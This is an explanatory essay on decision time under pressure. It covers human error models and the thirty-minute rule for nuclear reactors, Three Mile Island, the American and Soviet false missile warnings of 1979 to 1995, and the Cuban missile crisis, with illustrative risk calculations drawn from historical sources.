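In an invented example, crews take 20 minutes on average to deal with a fault, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and 1 per cent of them would get it wrong however long they had. About 17 per cent fail with a 25-minute deadline, 3.3 per cent with 30 minutes and 1.1 per cent with 35 minutes. More time than that barely lowers the failure rate, because nearly all the remaining failures are crews who would get it wrong anyway. THERP's curve keeps falling as the crew gets more time, which makes it look as if enough time could correct any misunderstanding.

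IDHEAS still involves judgement. The error probabilities in the NRC's version for reactors at full power came from a panel of experts, while those in the later IDHEAS-ECA draw on compiled human error data.

### The thirty-minute rule

In many countries, designers follow a rule of thumb that safety systems should start automatically and be able to keep the plant safe for about half an hour without help from the operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains the rule. Operators may still act during the half hour, but the safety case (the owner's argument that the plant is safe) must not depend on their doing so.

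Suppose analysts estimate that a crew would understand a fault and be ready to act 18 minutes after the alarm, and that the action takes 10 minutes. The analysts still have to assume that the crew starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 40. If the plant stays safe without the action until minute 50, the design passes. If it stays safe only until minute 35, the owner should automate the action or build in more capacity. If the crew would need 45 minutes to understand the fault, the analysts have to use 45 instead of 30. The action would then end at minute 55, and the design would fail even with the 50-minute limit.

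ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to err just after an event starts, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. ONR tells inspectors that time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one. The rule can be relaxed where the choice is simple, and ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls and only ever has to stop the crane.

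Versions of the rule differ on when the 30 minutes begin. ONR counts from the moment the operators get a signal that a safety system is needed, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the event, which gives the crew less time if the alarm is slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant.

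The United States considered a time criterion but did not adopt one. The NRC began work on it in 1978, according to NRC's *Item B-17*. A 1982 estimate assumed that trained operators fail 1 time in 100 in the stressful early period and 1 time in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail 1 time in 10,000. On those figures, automating an early action makes failure a hundred times less likely, but NRC staff warned that a more detailed study could shift the balance of costs and benefits by a factor of ten to a hundred either way. In 2000 they closed the matter with no new requirement, judging that plants had dealt with the concern through better training, simulators and symptom-based procedures, which tell a crew how to respond to readings such as falling pressure without first identifying the fault.

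The American industry's own standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets criteria for deciding which actions designers may leave to operators and which they must automate. Its minimum waiting time varies. For one reactor design, the criteria let designers rely on operator action only after 7, 14 or 26 minutes, with longer waits for rarer and more serious events. The 2019 edition also covers validating and tracking the time limits for manual actions at operating plants.

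### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to relieve pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

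About two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The cooling system was still losing water, and steam forming inside it was pushing what remained up into the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The operators saw the level in that tank rising. Their training had taught them never to let it fill completely, and they concluded that the reactor had too much water. Before five minutes had passed, they had stopped one pump and reduced the flow from the other.

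The leak went on for about two hours and twenty minutes, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift got the crew to close a backup valve on the same pipe. By then the top of the core was uncovered, and about half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

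THERP's standard curve gives a crew a 1 in 10,000 chance of still lacking the right diagnosis after an hour. The Three Mile Island crew lacked it for more than two hours because the valve light and the pressuriser level both supported the wrong one. The extra time helped only when someone arrived who had not already been assuming that the valve was shut. SPAR-H can represent some of this by multiplying the error rate by 50 for misleading displays, 10 for poor training and 2 for high stress. Even after SPAR-H lowers the rate for extra time, these factors put the chance of a failed diagnosis at about 50 per cent.

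ONR's guidance includes a safeguard against this kind of mistake. During the first half hour, operators should not be able to switch off or turn down a correctly working safety system while the signal that started it persists. They can still start systems early and step in if one fails. At Three Mile Island, such a lock would have kept the water flowing when the crew first moved to reduce it, but they might have kept the same wrong diagnosis and throttled the pumps at minute 31.

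### A protective first step

The automatic response works because dropping the control rods and pumping in water protects the core in a wide range of faults, so it makes sense even before anyone knows what has gone wrong. If the alarm was false, the owner mostly loses some electricity sales while the crew checks and restarts the plant. Engineers can therefore set the trigger low and accept false alarms to avoid misses. Because the response is reversible, a mistaken crew can also reverse it, as happened at Three Mile Island.

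A president who hears of incoming missiles has no step like this. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and waiting may mean losing the missiles in silos. Sending bombers into the air comes closer, since they can turn back, but an adversary may see them take off and prepare to strike first, whereas a leaking valve does not react to what the operators do. Submarines on patrol could still retaliate later, so they give a president time, much as a larger water tank does for a reactor crew.

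An officer who orders an air strike cannot take back a bomb once it is dropped. Holding fire is reversible if the target will still be there tomorrow, and it protects any civilians nearby, but it does nothing for soldiers the target is already shelling. A forced delay on strikes or launches could give a commander the same half hour that reactor operators get, but without the automatic pumps that protect a reactor in the meantime.

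## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1995

Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia gave false alarms of nuclear attack. Officers dismissed every one, usually within minutes. These alarms are the closest thing to a real test of decision time in nuclear warning.

### The ladder of conferences

American satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves. Both sent data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Three other command posts worked from the same warnings: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, a command centre in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts.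 NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty officers could compare two displays.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes three levels of telephone conference for dealing with an alarm. In a missile display conference, duty officers compared their screens and NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

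| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

About one display conference in 26 concerned a possible threat. Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with sensor readings, one of a decaying rocket body and one of a Soviet training launch, and the other two began with computer errors. Display conferences therefore resolved all but two of the 147 detections that looked threatening. The counts leave out an unknown number of computer errors. NORAD told the senators that such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

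The high number of routine conferences was partly deliberate. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat. In the terms used earlier for medical tests, the designers set a low cut-off and relied on people to identify the false alarms.

The warning procedure also had a step that the senators do not list, the "NUCFLASH" call. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that under the rules the duty officer should have opened a NUCFLASH call to Brzezinski, the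 defence secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held off because no second radar detected the missile, and then the predicted time of impact passed. Waiting carried little risk because the missile was predicted to land in the sea.

Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly, which would have given him more time, but Odom pointed out that the data were too uncertain for anyone to decide with confidence.

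### The test attack of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. But *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, attributes the warning to attack simulation software that NORAD was using to test its computers and that got into the live warning display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure (Hartinger, 1980).

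Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes and says that the test data were live for three.

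By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off without him. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he also had the operational reports and was writing in secret.

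Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told the best-known story about this alarm, though it may describe a different one. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, and asked for confirmation before calling him. Odom rang back to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

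The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because Brzezinski told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and bomber crews started their engines in June but not in November. The number 2,200 also seems to come from the fault that caused the June alarm by turning zeros into twos.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

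NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip costing less than 50 cents failed in the equipment that assembled the messages and began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so the other posts saw missiles that NORAD's own screens did not show.

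This timeline of the night of 3 June, in Washington time, follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces. Podvig reconstructed the events from accounts that disagree on several points.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
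| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
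| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives its formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD contradicted the display within three minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile takes to arrive from the other side of the planet. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks.

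The extra half hour did not improve anyone's judgement. Nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false, the Pentagon's duty officer moved up to the more serious conference, and a command plane took off as a result. Hart and Goldwater say the move was meant to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and thinks the officers were following their checklists, which did not cover a display they distrusted. The operators at Three Mile Island also gained little from having more time while they kept to the procedure they had started.

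On 28 May, SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's had shown 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. After the 3 June alarm, NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared on 6 June. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June. But SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and ended its alert only after 17 minutes. Podvig asks why anybody sounded the alarm when everyone knew the system was producing false messages.

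GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. Podvig thinks this is a mistake. A White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports him, reporting that staff contained the alarm before it reached that level.

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After June, the officer was to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' direct feed first under most conditions. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing the lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. Comparing two screens takes very little time and would probably have kept the crews in their barracks on both days.

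### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the circumstances of the most famous Soviet alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a missile-warning bunker south of Moscow. The United States was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and relations were tense. The satellite system reported a missile launch from American territory, then four more. By the usual account, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the false reports.

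Petrov looked for visual confirmation of a launch, found none, and reported a false alarm to the command centre above him. In later interviews he said the decision took about five minutes. He reasoned partly that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, although Podvig cautions that the full story is more complicated. He also distrusted the new satellite system. Soviet ground radars could not yet have seen real missiles, so he had no independent sensor to consult. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had other sensors to check, which made their task much easier.

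How close this came to war depends on what would have happened if Petrov had passed the alarm on as real. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular version, in which only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a procedure with several more steps:

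1. The early-warning centres evaluate the alarm and pass it to the General Staff.
2. The duty officer there sets up a call between the political and military leaders.
3. If they agree to act, they issue a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to send a launch order but does not order a launch.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
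5. The leaders decide whether to launch, and may choose not to.

According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, and there would have been none. His account relies on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents on these incidents are available. He says the system could technically have launched on warning alone. The leaders might also have broken with procedure. Even so, if Petrov had reported that the attack was real, his report alone would probably not have led to a launch.

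The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States because it had no radars stationed far forward. Its planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Because they could not get more warning time, they instead built hardened silos and backup command posts so that enough missiles would survive to strike back. From the early 1980s they worked towards being able to fire while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions.

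### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It differed from earlier exercises in the series in at least four ways (National Security Archive, 2013). *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman) reports from American intelligence records that nuclear-armed Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany went on round-the-clock alert. A declassified American review concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

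Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Simon Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Eastern bloc archives, that the Able Archer exercise did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war. Putting some aircraft on alert is consistent with either view, because an army might do that as a precaution without expecting an attack. The exercise matters here mainly for its timing. A satellite alarm during Able Archer would have reached officers who were already watching for signs of a NATO strike and might have taken five missiles for the start of one.

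### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a Black Brant research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway's Arctic coast to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) counts this among the serious false alarms because it activated President Yeltsin's nuclear command system. By the usual account, officers took about eight minutes to determine from the rocket's track that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia.

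Any working radar would have detected the rocket, so a second sensor could not have shown that the alarm was false. The officers had to keep tracking the rocket, and each minute narrowed down where it could land. The fairly good relations between Russia and the United States should also have made an attack seem less likely. A single missile was an unlikely first strike, though planners did worry that one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind the radars before a larger attack.

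According to Podvig, the nuclear briefcase activated in 1995 first of all connects Russia's leaders to each other, and the most they can send from it at that stage is the preliminary command. This counts against the alarmed reading that Yeltsin had the means to order a nuclear war open on his desk. The activation shows that an alarm reached the head of state, which no American alarm of 1979 or 1980 did, but not that Yeltsin was close to ordering a launch. Since 2020, Russia's official doctrine has explicitly allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to reliable data about a missile launch, though Podvig doubts that launch on warning has become the preferred option.

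### Reading a perfect record

No false alarm led to a launch, so a few minutes were enough every time. How far this reassures depends on which alarms we count. If each of *n* independent alarms has the same chance *p* of fooling the people who check it, the chance that none does is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Even with a failure rate *p* of 2 per cent, there would be at least a 5 per cent chance of no failures among the 147 possible threats, so the clean record is consistent with any rate up to that. The United States was holding about 98 conferences a year on such threats, so a 2 per cent rate would mean about two failures a year, each of which would go up to the next level of conference. By the same test, *p* could be as high as 53 per cent for the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference. For the top level, *p* cannot be estimated, because no American president took part in any of these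 conferences.

The record of false alarms also comes from survivors. If 100 worlds each faced 20 serious alarms, and each alarm had a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, about 36 worlds would get through all 20. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 98 would. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of 20 alarms and no wars, so they could not tell from the record alone which kind of world they lived in. The problem is less severe in practice, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war and know that it had happened. It is still better to judge the warning system by things that survivors can observe without bias, such as how long each alarm lasted and what evidence ended it.

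Handling false alarms correctly does not show that officers would recognize a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if "stray and erroneous data" had come first. Officers who see thousands of harmless warnings learn to expect the next one to be harmless. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that the "complacency" about handling such alerts was disturbing.

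### Sagan and the optimists

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war in June 1980, and that people had correctly evaluated the false information the machines produced. They defended the order for bomber crews to start their engines as prudent, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many further steps were required before a nuclear mission. Brown had similarly told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected its errors before they could spread. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of near-disaster are exaggerated.

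In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan blames these alarms on the organisations as well as the chip. He treats them as "normal accidents", which happen because small faults in complicated, tightly connected systems sometimes combine in ways nobody planned for. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment or if relations had been tense. Officials who put each alarm down to a cheap part or a mistaken tape persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof and did not ask why it gave false warnings so easily.

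Much of the evidence from 1980 supports Sagan. The message that caused the June alarms was a safety check on the lines, so a precaution had created a new way to fail. In November 1979, Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports further false events in March 1980 that were linked to testing. NORAD got a separate test facility only later, at a cost of $16 million. The GAO found that four Air Force offices and eight contractors had shared responsibility for developing the computer system, and it testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

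People caught the errors, and NORAD caught the one on 6 June 1980 much faster than the one three days earlier. The computer errors of 1979 and 1980 were easy to catch because they arose after the sensors had collected their data, so staff could check the warnings against that data within minutes. The record gives less reason for confidence about a fault in the sensors themselves, or about a real rocket that looks like an attack.

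Odom was at the White House during these alarms and was not reassured. In the autumn of 1979, American war plans included a new option to launch missiles while under attack. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile silos were being attacked.

### A model with a clock in it

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, estimate the yearly probability of such a war with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works back through the events that have to combine to produce it. In their model, false alarms occur at random at an average rate, and war follows if leaders mistake one for an attack and launch. Their central estimates are around one per cent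 a year if leaders would launch on a false alarm only during a crisis, and around two per cent if they might also do so in calm times. The uncertainty ranges run from well under a tenth of a per cent to several per cent.

A stripped-down calculation with partly invented figures shows why the range is so wide and how decision time affects it:

chance of war per year = serious alarms per year × share of time spent in crisis × chance the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline × chance leaders then launch

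Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months amount to about 2.7 serious alarms a year. Suppose the two countries are in crisis 1 per cent of the time, and leaders facing an unresolved alarm in a crisis launch one time in ten. If staff take an average of τ minutes to expose a false alarm, with the same chance of doing so in each minute it remains unresolved, the chance that it is still unresolved after *t* minutes is e^(−t/τ). NORAD first contradicted the June 1980 display after three minutes, and several threat assessment conferences lasted five to eight minutes, so averages of three and six minutes are plausible.

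| Minutes before the deadline | Average of 3 minutes to expose a false alarm | Average of 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 600 |
| 6 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,800 |

Extending the time before the deadline from six minutes to twelve cuts the risk by a factor of seven if staff resolve alarms quickly, and by a factor of less than three if they are slow. Halving the time it takes to expose a false alarm reduces the risk as much as doubling the time before the deadline. Software that checked sensor data faster would therefore reduce the risk, as long as it did not add false alarms.

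The calculation assumes that, given enough time, leaders would recognise any false alarm. If 1 per cent of false alarms came from faults that every sensor shared, the risk could not fall below about 1 in 37,000 a year, however long leaders had. The calculation also assumes that alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. That is doubtful, because both sides move forces and watch each other more closely when they expect a fight.

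The risk estimate depends most on two guesses, how often crises happen and what leaders would do about an unresolved alarm during one. Raising either figure tenfold raises the risk tenfold. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 don't help estimate either figure because none happened during a confrontation. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, and that they remained virtually unknown for many years.

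## The Cuban missile crisis and the value of days

Officers dealing with the false missile warnings had minutes, but in October 1962 President Kennedy had most of a week to decide what to do about a real threat. White House tape recorders caught much of the argument, so we can compare what Kennedy and his advisers wanted on the first day with what they chose on the fifth.

On Tuesday 16 October, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. His advisers met before noon. In the transcript published by the JFK Library, they mostly discuss how large an air strike to launch. It could hit only the missiles, hit the airfields too, or prepare the way for an invasion. "We're certainly going to do number one," Kennedy said towards the end, meaning the strike on the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted that any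 strike come before the missiles were operational, because after that Soviet crews might fire any that survived.

*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali and Zelikow) is a transcript of the discussion when the group met again that evening. The CIA's deputy director expected the sites to be fully operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. McNamara raised the option of a naval blockade, backed by constant surveillance and a threat to retaliate against the Soviet Union. He conceded that this option did not seem very acceptable, but told the others to wait until they had worked on the alternatives. He also said that nobody had properly considered the consequences of any option, and asked for the plans and their likely results in writing.

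Kennedy had to act before the missiles became operational and before the news leaked, which McNamara guessed would happen in about a week. To delay the leak, Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including campaign trips, and pretended to have a cold when he needed to hurry back from Chicago.

### From air strike to blockade

Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, trace how opinion moved over the five days.

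| Date | New work or information | Where opinion stood |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | First photographs of the sites | Kennedy expects to bomb the missiles |
| 17 October | First detailed debate on a blockade; several advisers write memos | Most want some political step before a strike |
| 18 October | Photographs show sites for longer-range missiles | Towards attack in the morning, towards a blockade by night |
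| 19 October | Working groups write out the rival plans | Split again |
| 20 October | Kennedy reads both drafts | Blockade, with a strike ready within days |

Opinion among Kennedy's advisers shifted back and forth between an attack and a blockade. On 18 October new photographs showed sites for missiles that could reach most of the United States. McNamara called for prompt action, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, unanimously favoured an invasion. Yet that night Kennedy said in a dictated note, reproduced in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, that opinions had "obviously switched" to a blockade. The next day McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said after a sleepless night that he now wanted an air strike, and several others agreed.

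Kennedy would probably have ordered a strike if he had had to choose on 16 October, and he thought so too. In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), a transcript of a December broadcast, he said that with only a day to decide, his administration would probably not have "chosen as prudently". He added that the congressional leaders he briefed just before announcing the blockade had suggested a different course, and that five days of comparing the options would probably have changed their minds. Kennedy was not a neutral judge of his own decision, but the tape of 16 October supports his account of the first day.

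Historians disagree about when Kennedy decided. According to an account on the History News Network, he met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October to tell them his decision, not to consult them. Naftali and Zelikow write that just after that meeting he asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open. If the first account is right, the last two days served mainly to persuade the advisers.

### What the days were used for

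Officials spent some of the time checking that the threat was real. On the first evening Bundy asked how anybody knew what the missiles were and how far they could fly, and warned that acting on a bad guess would be catastrophic. By 20 October, U-2 flights had covered more than 95 per cent of the island, but the number of missiles ready to fire was still uncertain. The CIA's script for that day's briefing counted eight that could probably be fired, while the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record sixteen as operational.

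The advisers also learned that hitting only the missiles and nuclear storage sites would take 52 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), while preparing for an invasion would take 2,002. The Joint Chiefs opposed the small strike because it would leave Cuba's aircraft able to hit back. Kennedy preferred it because a big one would lead towards invasion and a wider war. McNamara warned that even a successful attack would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. According to a 21 October briefing recorded in Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, there were about 48 missiles on the island, of which the Americans had located only about 30.

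Writing the options down made the advisers respond to each other's arguments. Under Secretary of State George Ball compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist, argued for approaching Khrushchev before any attack, and his memo impressed Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who had favoured striking without warning. On 19 October the group split into two teams to prepare the rival cases. The Joint Chiefs had assumed that a blockade required a declaration of war, but government lawyers established that it did not. Then McNamara and some of the military representatives said that a strike might still work after a blockade had begun.

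That last point removed much of the reason to start with a strike. Kennedy could try a blockade and still bomb later, but not the other way around. Like the automatic pumps in a reactor, the blockade was a sensible first step under several different diagnoses.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the president and Khrushchev communicated almost daily after the blockade was announced on 22 October. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter that, according to the annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, vaguely offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took nearly twelve hours to arrive in full. The next day a public message added a demand that the Americans remove their own missiles from Turkey. The president accepted the first offer, and his brother privately assured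 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

On the first evening, Kennedy compared the Soviet move to the United States putting missiles in Turkey, which he said would be dangerous. Bundy had to point out that the United States already had missiles there. The same group probably would not have offered to trade those missiles that night.

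### What the delay cost

The missile threat grew while Kennedy's advisers deliberated. On 16 October they thought probably none of the missiles were operational, and by 28 October the CIA judged that all 24 medium-range launchers were. Kennedy agreed on 20 October that the threat got worse each day, and he expected about 50 operational missiles by mid-December. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this was the last chance to destroy them, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. But the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* show that he opposed a hasty attack and proposed waiting until 23 October.

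More time did not correct every mistake. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and that American intelligence never detected them there. Bundy doubted on the first evening that Khrushchev would give Castro nuclear warheads, and on 20 October the CIA's director still could not say whether any had arrived. McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 42,000. Even after five days of discussion, an air strike would have been more dangerous than Kennedy and his advisers knew. The blockade protected the Americans from this mistake because it did not depend on the warheads being absent.

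### Seconds on the bridge of B-59

The leaders' extra days did not give more time to the people enforcing their decisions. On 27 October a Soviet air defence unit in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Officers on the island gave the order to fire without asking Moscow, because the plane was about to leave their range. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a U-2 was shot down, the US would bomb the missile site responsible, but he held off.

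The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but word had not reached the submarine. The National Security Archive describes extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines in the area. Neither the American sailors nor the Joint Chiefs knew that these submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

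Accounts of what followed differ. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and the National Security Archive has published his recollection in English. He recalled that when B-59 surfaced, an American plane turned on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively, without contemplation". Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or only near it.

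Another submarine commander, Ryurik Ketov, told a more alarming version. In it, Savitsky did order a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman was blocking the narrow way down from the bridge. During the delay, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov's own account plays down the danger, so it is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. In both versions, an unplanned pause of seconds mattered.

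Delay therefore reduced one risk and added another, since each extra day brought more such encounters. The trade-off can be put into invented numbers. Suppose an early air strike has a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. A blockade has a 2 per cent chance of doing so through the leaders' decisions, plus 0.5 per cent for every day that ships and aircraft confront each other. After *n* days the total risk of the blockade is:

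1 − 0.98 × 0.995ⁿ

Over six days, roughly the time from Kennedy's speech to Khrushchev's withdrawal, the slow response carries a risk of about 5 per cent, half that of the strike. After 17 days the two risks are equal. Nobody knows the true figures, but a slow response is safer only if it ends before the growing risk of local accidents cancels its advantage.

### 1914 and 1962

The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the missile crisis with the outbreak of the First World War in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972). He coded statements in the messages and memos of the leaders of 1914. As the crisis grew worse, they wrote more about the shortage of time and saw fewer options for themselves, but believed their enemies still had several. Each government could then conclude that only the other side was able to stop. Holsti found that the leaders of 1962 were also aware of time pressure, but worked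 to relieve it for both themselves and their opponents.

The 1914 crisis was longer than the Cuban one. Thirty-seven days passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's entry into the war. Austria-Hungary spent nearly four weeks preparing an ultimatum to Serbia, largely in secret, and then allowed 48 hours for a reply. Germany later gave Russia 12 hours to halt its mobilisation. Washington also deliberated in secret in 1962, but the blockade set no deadline for Khrushchev to comply. It was only on the evening of 27 October that Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin the Americans needed an answer the next day.

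Two cases cannot show that the difference in time pressure decided the outcome. The armies of 1914 also had mobilisation plans that put whichever side moved second at a disadvantage, and the leaders of 1962 knew that a war might destroy their own countries. The comparison does suggest that the number of days in a crisis is a poor measure of decision time, because in 1914 one side used up most of the days before the other knew it had a decision to make.

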